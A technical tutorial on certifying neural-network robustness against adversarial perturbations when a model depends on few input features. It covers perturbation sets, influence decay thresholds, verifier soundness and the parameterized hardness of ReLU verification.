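# Certifying robustness when a model depends on only a few input features

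## What a robustness certificate is and what it means to depend on few features

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the numerals 0 to 9 for a scanned digit, or "will repay" and "will default" for a loan application. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer for a given input stays the same under every change in a stated set. Researchers began to want such proofs after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network misclassifies after someone alters them slightly, often invisibly. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks that come with guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a decade in which defences repeatedly withstood the known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. A certificate covers every attack within the stated set of changes, including those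 not yet invented.

Proving that a model is robust takes a lot of computation, partly because the input has many features. Features are the coordinates of the input, such as pixels in an image, columns in a table, or token positions in a text. Even a small image has hundreds of them, and all of them may change at once. If only a few features matter to the model's answer, the proof can take much less computation. Whether it does depends on what "only a few features matter" means, because people use the phrase for several quite different properties.

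### Margin and perturbation set

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for an input with n features. The classifier computes one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Call that class y, and keep y fixed while the input varies. The margin at a changed input x′ is

M(x′) = (score of y at x′) − (highest score of any other class at x′).

While M is positive, the answer is still y. The perturbation set S contains all the changed inputs against which the answer must hold, and a certificate is a proof that M(x′) > 0 for every x′ in S. (Papers differ in sign. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, maximise the lead of a rival class and need the result to be negative, which is the same condition.)

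This definition does not require y to be the correct label. If a network confidently classifies a 7 as a 1, a certificate proves only that it will classify every input in S as a 1, as Brau and colleagues point out. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, studies the stricter requirement that the model be correct at every point of the perturbation set. Checking this would require knowing the true label of every perturbed input, which a certificate in the usual sense does not need because it concerns only stability.

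Most work uses one of three perturbation sets, and a toy model with three features is enough to tell them apart. Let every feature lie between 0 and 1, let the input be x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and let the margin be

M(x) = 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.45,

which is 1.05 at x.

| Perturbation set | Which changes it permits | Smallest margin in the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, radius 0.1 | every feature, each by at most 0.1 | −0.05 |
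| L2, radius 0.1 | every feature, but the square root of the summed squared changes is at most 0.1 | 0.35 |
| L0, one feature | any one feature, to any value between 0 and 1 | −1.95 |

The L∞ set is a box. Its worst corner is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), where each feature has moved 0.1 in the harmful direction and the margin has dropped by 0.1 × (6 + 3 + 2) = 1.1. The L2 set is a ball inside that box, where the margin drops by at most 0.1 × √(36 + 9 + 4) = 0.7, so the answer doesn't change. Under L0, the attacker can flip the answer by setting x₁ to 0, which lowers the margin by 3, or by setting x₂ to 1. Changing x₃ alone can't flip the answer, because its worst value leaves a margin of 0.05.

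So the same model at the same input is robust in one sense but not in the other two. The gap between the box and the ball also widens with the number of features, n. A corner of the box is √n times as far from x as the surface of the ball, or 28 times as far for a 28-by-28 image.

The toy model was easy to certify because its margin is linear, and the worst case for a linear margin has a formula. Linear classifiers are therefore certifiable, but not necessarily robust. Brau and colleagues stress that the two properties are independent. A linear classifier with small margins gets tiny certificates, and it may be impossible to prove that a network is hard to fool even when it is.

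ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, are piecewise linear. They alternate linear layers with the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which acts on each neuron separately. With one hidden layer of m neurons, the scores are W₂·ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices (Maleki and Adibi write it this way, leaving out the constant terms). Each hidden neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function of x. But there can be as many as 2ᵐ patterns, and a single perturbation set may contain inputs with many different patterns.

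### What a failed attack, a certificate and an exact verdict each establish

Two neurons and one feature t are enough to show what goes wrong. Let t range over [−1, 1], let the original input be t = 0.5, and take the margin

M(t) = c + ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t)

for some constant c. To the right of 0 the margin is flat at c + 1. To the left it slopes down and reaches c at t = −1.

An attack searches S for a point where the margin is no longer positive. The search can miss such a point, so a failed attack is some evidence of robustness but not proof. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin and moves back into S whenever a step leaves it. Suppose c = −0.2. At t = 0.5 the slope is zero, so PGD stops there and misses t = −1, where the margin is −0.2. In practice people restart the search from random points, which fixes the problem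 in one dimension but helps much less in a thousand.

If c = 0.5, the smallest margin is 0.5 and the answer holds everywhere. A quick way to try to prove this is to bound each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is valid but too loose to prove robustness. It lets both neurons take their worst values at once, but the first is 0 only at t = −1, where the second is also 0. A verifier that works this way has to return "unknown". An exact verifier would split the problem at t = 0, solve two linear cases, and return "robust". With c = −0.2, the same split finds the counterexample t = −1.

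*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it declares robust is robust, and complete if it declares robust everything that is. A certificate requires soundness. Completeness alone guarantees little, and the paper notes that an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, even though it can miss some. Bounding neurons one by one is sound but incomplete. An exact verifier is both sound and complete given enough time, but it may need a lot of time because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Randomized smoothing, which replaces the model with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives certificates that hold only with high probability.

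An "unknown" result therefore doesn't mean "not robust", and on real networks the difference is large. Maleki and Adibi report an example on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, in which at most 48% of the images could be robust under an L∞ perturbation set. A fast, loose verifier certified 14%. A slower, tighter one certified 22%, but failed to converge on some images. Running the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remaining images certified 36%. The true figure is between 36% and 48%, and the 12% of images in between had neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample.

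A counterexample is also much easier to check than a proof, because you can just run the network on it and look at the output. The rules of the yearly verification contest reflect this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers mostly don't know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Since 2026 the counterexample has to lie exactly in the perturbation set, with no numerical tolerance, because a tolerance enlarges the set, and a point just outside the original set could then refute a correct proof.

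A verifier could still report "robust" because of a bug that no attack exposes. SoundnessBench, a test set described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), is designed to catch such bugs. Every instance in it has a counterexample, and some counterexamples are deliberately hard for PGD to find, so a verdict of "robust" most likely means a bug. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports an implementation bug in popular verifiers, along with numerical tolerance problems.

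Even a bug-free proof is usually about the network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision and order of the operations, and these misled every verifier they tested. A gap that large has to be created deliberately, but nearly all the work on the subject proves robustness only up to this caveat.

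### Four meanings of "few features"

In the simplest sense, a function depends on few features if it completely ignores all but k of its inputs. O'Donnell (2021), in his textbook on Boolean functions (functions of bits), calls such a function a k-junta, meaning that f(x) = g(x_{i₁}, …, x_{iₖ}) for some g and some fixed list of k coordinates. The idea carries over to other inputs and to real-valued outputs. In the version that *Testing k-submodularity* (2026) uses, two inputs that agree on the k relevant coordinates must give the same output. This is the best case for certification because changes to the other features can't affect the margin, so a problem with n features becomes a problem with k. If the features are bits, checking 2ᵏ cases is enough, whatever n is.

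Influence may instead decay without reaching zero. Take M(x) = c + x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + …, with the i-th feature weighted by 2⁻ⁱ. M depends on every feature, so it is not a junta on any smaller set. But moving all the features after the tenth by up to 1 each shifts the margin by less than 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001. If the worst change to the first ten leaves a margin of 0.05, the rest can't change the answer. A proof of this kind examines a few retained features in full and only bounds the joint effect of the others, the tail. It needs an influence bound for each tail feature, which is a proven upper limit on how much the margin changes per unit change of that feature, anywhere in S.

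A model can also use many features overall but only a few near a given input. Suppose a model uses x₁ as a switch, with features 2 to 11 used when it is on and features 12 to 21 when it is off. Near an input where the switch is firmly on, only eleven features matter. Similarly, in a ReLU network, a feature has no effect near an input if it reaches the output only through neurons that stay off over the whole perturbation set. A zero slope at the input doesn't guarantee this. In the two-neuron example, the slope at t = 0.5 was zero, but for c = −0.2 a change in t still flipped the answer.

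In the remaining sense, a model depends on few directions, which is easy to confuse with being a junta. A multi-index model is a function g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows, so the output depends on k weighted sums of the features. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) defines it equivalently as a function that depends only on the projection of the input onto a subspace of dimension at most k. Statisticians have studied such models for decades, as *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) recounts. Any ReLU network with fewer first-layer neurons than input features is a multi-index model, and *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) mentions the alternative name "subspace junta". But each direction may mix all the features, so a network with 784 input pixels and 20 first-layer neurons depends on at most 20 directions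 but typically on all 784 pixels.

The simplest case is a model that depends only on the average brightness of the image. It has one direction, but every pixel has weight 1/784, so there is no small set of pixels to retain. How far an attacker can move the average depends on the perturbation set. An L∞ change of radius 0.1 can shift it by up to 0.1, the same as for a model that depends on a single pixel. An L2 change of the same radius can shift it by up to 0.1/28, and a one-pixel change by up to 1/784. Having few directions can still help a proof, because the verifier only has to examine g over the k-dimensional image of S under W.

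All four are properties of the model. Whether the attacker may change only a few features (an L0 attacker) is a property of the perturbation set, and is independent of them. Gourdeau, for example, lets the attacker change up to ρ bits, regardless of the function being attacked. A model that depends on few features can even be harder to defend against an L0 attacker. If the model is a 3-junta and the attacker may set any three features freely, the attacker can overwrite everything the model uses and obtain any answer the model ever gives, so no certificate exists unless the model is constant. The same 3-junta is easy to certify against small L∞ changes.

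### Average influence is not worst-case influence

The word "influence" can also mislead, because it can refer to an average, whereas a certificate must cover the worst case. For a function of bits, O'Donnell defines the influence of bit i as the probability, over a uniformly random input, that flipping bit i changes the output.

The AND of 30 bits is 1 if all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. At the all-ones input, flipping any one bit changes the output. But flipping a given bit changes the output only when the other 29 bits are all 1, so the average influence of each bit is 2⁻²⁹, about two in a billion. Someone who drew a million random inputs and flipped each bit of each one in turn would have roughly a 3% chance of seeing the output change even once, so they would likely conclude, wrongly, that none of the features matters.

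A network can compute this function on bits with a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₃₀ − 29). The neuron depends on only one direction in input space, but that direction weights all 30 features equally. Its output is sensitive to every feature near the all-ones input and to none near the all-zeros input.

Theorems about average influence are useful for describing a function on most inputs, but not for ruling out an attack on the rest. Friedgut's theorem, which *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017) treats for both kinds of input, states that a Boolean function whose influences have a bounded sum agrees with a function of few coordinates on all but a small fraction of inputs. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (Bao, Gao and Yao, 2026) likewise relates the influence outside a set of k features to the distance from the nearest k-junta, measured as the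 fraction of inputs on which two functions differ. By that measure the 30-bit AND is almost indistinguishable from the constant 0, since the two differ on only one input in 2³⁰, but an attacker needs only that input. A high average influence does show that a feature matters somewhere.

Testing at the right input instead of random ones is not enough by itself, because an influence bound has to hold throughout the perturbation set, including at points where other features have already changed. Suppose the input to the AND has exactly two zeros. O'Donnell calls the number of bits whose single flip changes the output the sensitivity at that input, and here it is 0. Yet flipping both zeros changes the output.

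## How fast influence must decay for a certificate to be cheap

Once every feature has an influence bound that holds throughout the perturbation set S, a certificate takes only addition. Write Lᵢ for the influence bound on feature i, and δᵢ = x′ᵢ − xᵢ for the change an attacker makes to that feature. Start at x and change the features one at a time until you reach x′. The i-th step moves the margin by at most Lᵢ|δᵢ|, so

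M(x′) ≥ M(x) − (L₁|δ₁| + L₂|δ₂| + … + Lₙ|δₙ|).

At each intermediate point, some features have their new values and the rest have their old ones. Restoring a feature's old value never takes a point out of a box or ball around x, or out of an L0 set, so the path stays inside S. But the i-th step starts from a point where the earlier features have changed, so measuring influence only at x is not enough, as with the AND at an input with two zeros.

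The attacker wants to make the bracketed sum as large as possible. The loss is the largest value of that sum over S. The answer is certified if M(x) exceeds the loss.

| Perturbation set | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| L∞, radius r | r × (L₁ + … + Lₙ) |
| L2, radius r | r × √(L₁² + … + Lₙ²) |
| L0, k features, each by at most 1 | the sum of the k largest Lᵢ |

(The L2 row is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The worst attack changes each feature in proportion to its Lᵢ.)

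For the three-feature toy model, the L∞ and L2 formulas give the exact drop in the margin because the model is linear. For most models the true drop is smaller, but no one can prove a smaller drop from the Lᵢ alone. This is because the function M(x) − (L₁|δ₁| + … + Lₙ|δₙ|) has exactly these influence bounds and drops by the full amount the formulas give.

Given the Lᵢ, the calculation takes about n multiplications. Computing good Lᵢ for a real network, for instance by bounding its slopes layer by layer, takes more work.

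### The decay thresholds

Sort the features so that L₁ is the largest, and suppose the bounds fall off as a power law, Lᵢ = C·i⁻ᵃ. For a > 1, comparing the sum with an integral gives

1 + 2⁻ᵃ + 3⁻ᵃ + … + n⁻ᵃ < 1 + ∫₁^∞ t⁻ᵃ dt = 1 + 1/(a − 1),

however large n is. At a = 1 the sum is about ln n + 0.58, and below 1 it grows like n¹⁻ᵃ. The L2 loss involves squares, so 2a takes the place of a and the threshold drops to 1/2.

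| Decay exponent | L∞ loss grows like | L2 loss grows like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a > 1 | constant | constant |
| a = 1 | ln n | constant |
| 1/2 < a < 1 | n¹⁻ᵃ | constant |
| a = 1/2 | √n | √(ln n) |
| a < 1/2 | n¹⁻ᵃ | n^(1/2 − a) |

We can illustrate these rates with a model that has 10,000 features, C = 1, a radius of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 at the input. We compare three influence profiles: a = 2, a = 1, and a flat profile in which every feature has an influence of 0.0104. This value gives the flat profile the same root of the sum of squares as a = 2.

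| Profile | Sum of Lᵢ | L∞ loss | L2 loss | Effective number of features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 2 | 1.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| a = 1 | 9.79 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 58 |
| flat | 104 | 10.4 | 0.10 | 10,000 |

With a margin of 0.5, all three models are certified against L2 changes, but only the first is certified against L∞ changes. The flat model misses L∞ certification by a factor of 20, even though no single feature can move its margin by more than about 0.001 within the box.

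The effective number of features in the last column is (L₁ + … + Lₙ)² / (L₁² + … + Lₙ²). It is 1 if a single feature has all the influence and n if all features share it equally. Its square root is the ratio of the L∞ loss to the L2 loss at the same radius. So the loss over the box is at most √n times the loss over the ball, and only about 1.6 times for a model with an effective number of 2.5.

In the first model, where a = 2, going from 10,000 to a million features raises the L∞ loss by only 0.00001. When a = 1, the same increase in features raises the loss by 0.46.

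The ranking reverses under an L0 attack. Changing the top feature by 1 can lower the score of either of the first two models by up to 1, more than the margin, so neither is certified against even a one-feature change. Each changed feature lowers the flat model's score by at most 0.0104, so that model is certified against changes to any 48 features.

The sum of the Lᵢ can also stay bounded without decay if all the influences shrink as features are added. Hegland and Wasilkowski (2018), in *On Tractability of Approximation for a Special Space of Functions*, use the mean of n features as their model example, where every influence is 1/n and the sum is 1 for any n. They measure distance as √((1/n)·Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²), because the ordinary Euclidean distance between two typical points keeps growing as features are added. This scaled distance is never more than the largest change in any one feature. So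 if a margin changes by at most K per unit of scaled distance, its L∞ loss is at most rK, whatever n is. A high-resolution image might behave this way, since splitting a pixel into four also splits its influence. The sum certificate would then still work, even though the effective number of features is enormous.

### Examining a few features and bounding the rest

If the a = 2 model has a margin of only 0.10 at the input, the plain sum fails because the loss is still 0.16. Most of that loss comes from the first feature, which accounts for 0.1, while the other 9,999 together account for 0.0645.

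The first feature ranges over an interval of length 0.2. Cut the interval into three equal pieces and evaluate the margin at the centre of each, with all the other features at their original values. Every point in S is now within 0.0333 of some centre in the first feature, so its margin is below that centre's by at most

0.0333 + 0.0645 = 0.098.

If the margin is at least 0.10 at all three centres, the answer is certified. One of the centres is x itself, so this takes only two new evaluations. Two pieces wouldn't be enough, since the error would be 0.05 + 0.0645 = 0.1145.

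The margin may be smaller at an outer centre, where the influence bounds allow it to be as low as 0.033. If the margin is smaller, you can cut the piece around that centre more finely. But finer cuts of the first feature cannot bring the error below 0.0645, the amount the other features contribute.

In general, choose k retained features and leave the rest in the tail. For an L∞ set the tail loss is

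τ = r × (Lₖ₊₁ + … + Lₙ).

Let m be the smallest margin the attacker can reach by moving only the retained features. The smallest margin over all of S is at least m − τ, and at most m because the attacker can leave the tail alone. If m > τ, the answer is certified. If m ≤ 0, there is a counterexample that changes only retained features. If 0 < m ≤ τ, you have to retain more features or find tighter influence bounds.

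How many features you need to retain depends on the decay. For a power law with a > 1, the same integral comparison gives τ ≤ rC·k¹⁻ᵃ/(a − 1), so it suffices to retain

k ≥ (rC / ((a − 1)τ))^(1/(a − 1))

features, regardless of n. With C = 1 and r = 0.1, the exact numbers are as follows.

| Influence bounds | Retained for a tail loss of 0.01 | Retained for a tail loss of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
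| i^(−1.5) | 400 | 40,000 |
| i⁻² | 10 | 100 |
| i⁻³ | 2 | 7 |
| halving each time (1, 1/2, 1/4, …) | 5 | 8 |

So a > 1 is enough to make the loss independent of dimension, but a = 1.5 doesn't help much if you want to examine the retained features exhaustively. The L2 ball requires fewer retained features. With the a = 2 profile, it needs only 3 for a tail loss of 0.01 and 15 for 0.001.

### What the retained features cost

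Cutting the retained features into pieces produces a grid, and multiplying the numbers of pieces gives the number of cells. Cutting each of k features in half gives 2ᵏ cells. The table below continues the a = 2 example. Its first column is the total error, which includes both the size of a cell and the tail. The margin at every cell's centre has to exceed this error. The last two rows are lower bounds that hold however the cuts are distributed among the features.

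| Total error | Features worth cutting | Cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.098 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 78 (13 × 3 × 2) |
| 0.02 | 9 | at least 4.7 million |
| 0.01 | 19 | at least about 10¹⁵ |

These counts would hardly change with a billion features instead of 10,000. In that sense, the amount of computation does not depend on the dimension. But it grows exponentially with the number of features retained, and that number increases as the margin shrinks.

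Choosing the points better would help, but only up to a limit. Suppose the true margin is 0.01 everywhere, and you try to prove it positive using only evaluations and the Lᵢ. The distance between two points here is the size of the change in each feature, multiplied by its Lᵢ and summed over the features. If some point x* in S is at distance 0.01 or more from every point you evaluated, then the function that equals the distance to x*, capped at 0.01, satisfies the same influence bounds and matches all your evaluations, but is 0 at x*. So every point in S must be less than 0.01 from a point you evaluated.

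For the a = 2 profile, comparing volumes over the first k features shows that a margin of ε requires at least (r/ε)ᵏ/k! evaluations, for every k. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 2,750 at k = 10. With ε = 0.001, it is about 10⁴² at k = 100. At ε = 0.01 the bound is far below the number of evaluations the grid needs, so better methods may exist for moderate margins. For small margins, avoiding exponential growth requires information beyond evaluations and influence bounds, such as the network's weights.

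### Smoothness alone does not help

This kind of counting belongs to information-based complexity, the study of how many measurements of an unknown function are needed to approximate, integrate or minimise it. The standard problem is uniform approximation, which means finding, for any M in a known class, a function g within ε of M at every point.

Uniform approximation is closely related to finding a minimum. If g is within ε of M everywhere and the minimum of g is above ε, then M is positive everywhere, which certifies robustness. The point where g is smallest has a margin within 2ε of the true minimum, so it's a good candidate for an attack. Krieg (2019), in *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems*, proves this factor of 2 and a converse. If the class of functions is convex and symmetric (it contains the average of any two members and the negative of each), then finding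 a near-optimal point from function values is essentially as hard as approximating the function everywhere. His proof uses a function that vanishes at every evaluated point, much like the capped distance above.

Even smooth functions, which can't have narrow dips, can require exponentially many measurements in high dimension. In 2009, Novak and Woźniakowski studied infinitely differentiable functions on the unit cube whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. They proved that any method needs at least 2^⌊n/2⌋ measurements to guarantee an error below 1, although answering 0 without taking any measurements already guarantees an error of at most 1. For 784 pixels, that is about 10¹¹⁸ measurements. If only the derivatives up to some fixed even order are bounded, Krieg shows that for small ε the number grows even faster, roughly like n^(n/2).

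Weimar (2013), in *Several Approaches to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, gives a proof that shows where the hardness comes from. The proof groups the features in pairs, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₃ + x₄, and so on, where each z ranges over an interval of length 2. It uses functions that are linear in each z separately, such as 3 + z₁ − 2z₁z₂.

- On an interval of length 2, a straight line with slope s reaches a height of at least |s| somewhere, above or below zero. So none of these functions has a derivative larger than its own largest value, and scaling that value to 1 puts the function in the class.
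- With s pairs, the functions have 2ˢ free coefficients. Fewer than 2ˢ linear measurements can't pin them down, so some nonzero function gives 0 on every measurement.
- That function and its negative look the same, and any answer is wrong by at least 1 for one of them.

No feature in this construction is individually important. The difficulty comes from having many features of equal standing that can interact in every combination.

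### Weights that restore tractability

*Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) points out that functions from real problems usually have more structure than this worst case. For example, some features may matter more than others. Weimar gives feature j a weight γⱼ and requires the slope along it to be at most γⱼ, so γⱼ is an influence bound in the sense used so far. He also requires the mixed derivative in features i and j to be at most γᵢγⱼ, so two unimportant features can interact only very weakly. He bounds the mixed derivatives of larger groups by the product of their weights in the same way.

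The proof by pairs still works, except that each group now needs a total weight of at least 2. The less weight there is, the fewer groups you can form. Weimar obtains a lower bound of

½ × 2^((γ₁ + … + γₙ)/(2 + G))

measurements, where G is an upper limit on the weights. The exponent contains the same sum of influences that sets the loss in the L∞ certificate.

For weights that fall like j^(−β), his results are:

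| Decay of the weights | Measurements needed for uniform error ε |
| --- | --- |
| β = 0 | exponential in n |
| 0 < β < 1 | less than exponential in n and 1/ε, but more than any polynomial |
| β = 1 | grows at least like a power of n (Weimar leaves open whether a polynomial suffices) |
| β > 1 | at most a polynomial in 1/ε, whatever n is |

The last case is called strong polynomial tractability. The threshold is the same as for the L∞ loss, and Weimar finds that requiring infinitely many derivatives instead of one per feature doesn't change it.

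A polynomial in 1/ε is much better than the 10⁴² evaluations above. The improvement comes from product weights limiting how features combine, whereas influence bounds only limit each feature separately. The polynomial can still be large, because its degree in Weimar's upper bound is just above 2/(β − 1) for β between 1 and 2. This expression equals 2 at β = 2 and 20 at β = 1.1.

Hegland and Wasilkowski quantify how much limiting interactions between features can simplify a function. They split the function into terms, each depending on a particular group of features, and set tighter limits on the size of terms with more features. In their setting, an error of 10⁻² requires only terms with at most 5 features, and 10⁻⁴ requires only terms with at most 8, regardless of the total number of features, n. All n features may still appear across the terms. However, they measure error as a kind of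 average over inputs, so the omitted terms could still add up to something large at a particular input.

How fast the weights must decay can depend heavily on whether error is measured on average or in the worst case. Ebert, Kritzer and Pillichshammer (2022), in *Tractability of approximation in the weighted Korobov space in the worst-case setting*, survey both for a class of periodic functions. If arbitrary linear measurements are allowed and the weights fall like j^(−β), approximation in average (root-mean-square) error is strongly polynomially tractable for any β > 0, while the same result for uniform (worst-case) error requires β > 1.

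*L∞-approximation in Korobov spaces with Exponential Weights* (Kritzer, Pillichshammer and Woźniakowski, 2018) discusses a formula that shows the reason for the difference. If we measure the N components of the function that can be largest, the best achievable average error is √λ, where λ belongs to the largest component left out. For uniform error, we have to add up the λs of all the components left out, because they could all peak at the same input. When the λs fall exponentially, the sum is about as large as its first term, so the two kinds of error behave almost alike.

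How these thresholds compare depends on what the weights mean. In the periodic class, γⱼ divides a squared coefficient, so it corresponds to a squared influence, and β > 1 means that influences fall faster than j^(−1/2). This is consistent with Weimar's threshold, because a function in the periodic class can't reach the maximum influence for every feature at once. The class bounds the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by its weight. An L2 attacker is under the same kind of constraint, and the threshold for the L2 loss is also 1/2.

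Most of Weimar's upper bounds allow arbitrary linear measurements, such as averages over the whole cube, which a single run of a network can't provide. Ebert and colleagues report that for the periodic class the β > 1 threshold also holds with function values alone, though the known guarantees are weaker. For β = 2 and enough smoothness, the number of measurements grows roughly like ε⁻³ with function values and ε⁻² with arbitrary linear measurements.

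Neither the lower nor the upper bounds apply directly to verifying a network. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) remarks that applications often involve one particular function, and that the worst case over a class is the best guarantee available to someone who knows only that the function belongs to the class. A verifier can use the network's weights, so 2^⌊n/2⌋ is not a lower bound on its work. The upper bounds cover the number of measurements but not the computation needed to minimise g afterwards, which may be hard. They also assume bounded mixed derivatives, an assumption that even a single neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) violates, because its slope in x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 as x₂ varies.

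## What stays hard even with few features

Once you have bounded the tail, only the d retained features are left to examine, perhaps 5 or 10 of them. Even if you can read the network's weights, the work generally grows exponentially with d, and a much better method probably doesn't exist. Reading the weights does make the problem easy for a shallow network with two or three retained features.

### Listing the linear regions

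For now, let n be the number of neurons in each hidden layer (not the number of features), and let l be the number of layers including the output layer, so there are l − 1 hidden layers.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between off and on along a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. Geometry limits how many regions n hyperplanes can create. The maximum is

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

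where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d this grows like nᵈ, much more slowly than the 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

The first layer is linear inside each of these regions, so the second layer's neurons also switch along hyperplanes there and cut the region into at most about nᵈ pieces. Repeating this for every hidden layer gives about n^((l−1)d) regions, and the margin is linear on each of them. If linear inequalities describe the perturbation set, as they do for an L∞ box, a linear program can find the smallest margin over the part of each region that lies in the set. The smallest of all these values determines exactly whether the model is robust on the set. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives this algorithm and proves that it takes n^((l−1)d) steps, times a polynomial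 in the size of the problem.

For n = 100, l = 3 and d = 5, that is 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. The formula for hyperplanes gives somewhat smaller limits:

| Retained features | Regions with one hidden layer of 100 | Regions with two hidden layers of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | 10,201 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 26 million |
| 3 | 166,751 | 28 billion |
| 5 | 79 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

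Solving one linear program for each of 6 × 10¹⁵ regions would take about 200 years at a million programs per second. A particular network may have far fewer regions, especially within a small perturbation set, but the worst case is already impractical with five features and two hidden layers.

### Why a much faster method is unlikely

An algorithm whose running time is exponential in d can still be much faster than one that takes nᵈ steps. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ·n² steps needs about a billion, whereas nᵈ is 10³⁰ because d is in the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in f(d)·Nᶜ steps, where N is the size of the problem, f is any function, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d.

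Froese and colleagues show that verification is very unlikely to have a fixed-parameter algorithm. They study whether a network with one output has an input that makes the output positive. If the output is the margin with its sign reversed, such an input is a counterexample. For l layers, this problem is W[l−1]-hard in d. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy, and most complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in each class have no fixed-parameter algorithm. If a problem is W[1]-hard, a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1], including finding a k-clique (k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other). Each extra layer raises the proven hardness of verification by one level of the hierarchy.

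They also prove a bound on the running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture holds that solving 3-SAT (deciding whether some assignment satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each) takes time exponential in the number of variables, with an exponent proportional to that number. If the conjecture is true, then at any fixed depth the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d. Listing the regions is "essentially optimal" in this sense. The bound puts little restriction on constants. For example, it doesn't rule out dividing the exponent by 10, which would reduce the 10²⁰ above to 100.

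The proof turns a clique problem into a network with one hidden layer. The problem is to find a clique with one node of each colour in a graph whose nodes have k colours. The network has one input per colour.

- Give every node a whole number, chosen so that all sums of two numbers are different. For example, the red nodes could be 1 and 2, and the blue nodes 4 and 8, so the red–blue sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10.
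- For each node with number w, add a spike that equals 1 when the input for its colour is w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. Three neurons are enough: ReLU(8(x − w + 1/8)) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w − 1/8)).
- For each edge, add a similar spike in the sum of two inputs, with a half-width of 1/4. If nodes 1 and 8 share an edge, there is a spike where the red and blue inputs add up to 9. No other red–blue pair has that sum.

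With k = 3, a clique sets off three node spikes and three edge spikes, for a total of 6. Without a clique, at least one colour or pair of colours contributes nothing, so the total is at most 5. After subtracting 5, the output is positive for some input exactly when the graph has a clique. Each input that sets off a node spike is within 1/8 of a node's number, so the sum of two such inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of the two nodes' numbers and can't set off another edge's spike.

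This network has only k inputs and three neurons per node or edge, so a fast verifier for networks with few inputs would also find small cliques quickly. All the spikes fit in a box, so the hardness applies to L∞ sets. It also applies to approximation, because the largest output is either 1 or at most 0, and estimating it to within a constant factor would settle the clique problem.

With two or more hidden layers, computing influence bounds that are guaranteed to be nearly tight is also hard, even for few features, though loose bounds still take little computation. If you pass the output through one more ReLU, the network is zero everywhere when there is no clique and varies somewhere when there is one. Any estimate of its steepest slope that is correct to within a constant factor would therefore show whether there is a clique.

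Having few inputs does make some other questions about networks easier to answer. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, consider whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. For a layer with d inputs, their search takes at most d steps and needs to try only d + 1 neurons at each step, so with five inputs it has at most about 6⁵ = 7,776 branches, however wide the layer is.

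### Depth and random noise

If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input. One real number can encode many choices in its digits, and the layers can read them one at a time. Take x = 472. The first hidden layer counts how many of 100, 200, …, 900 are at most x, which gives 4. The second layer gets 7 from x − 400 = 72, and the third gets 2. The remaining layers check whether these three choices solve a given problem. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues uses digits in a larger base. The same construction can spread k choices over d inputs and read them with about k/d layers.

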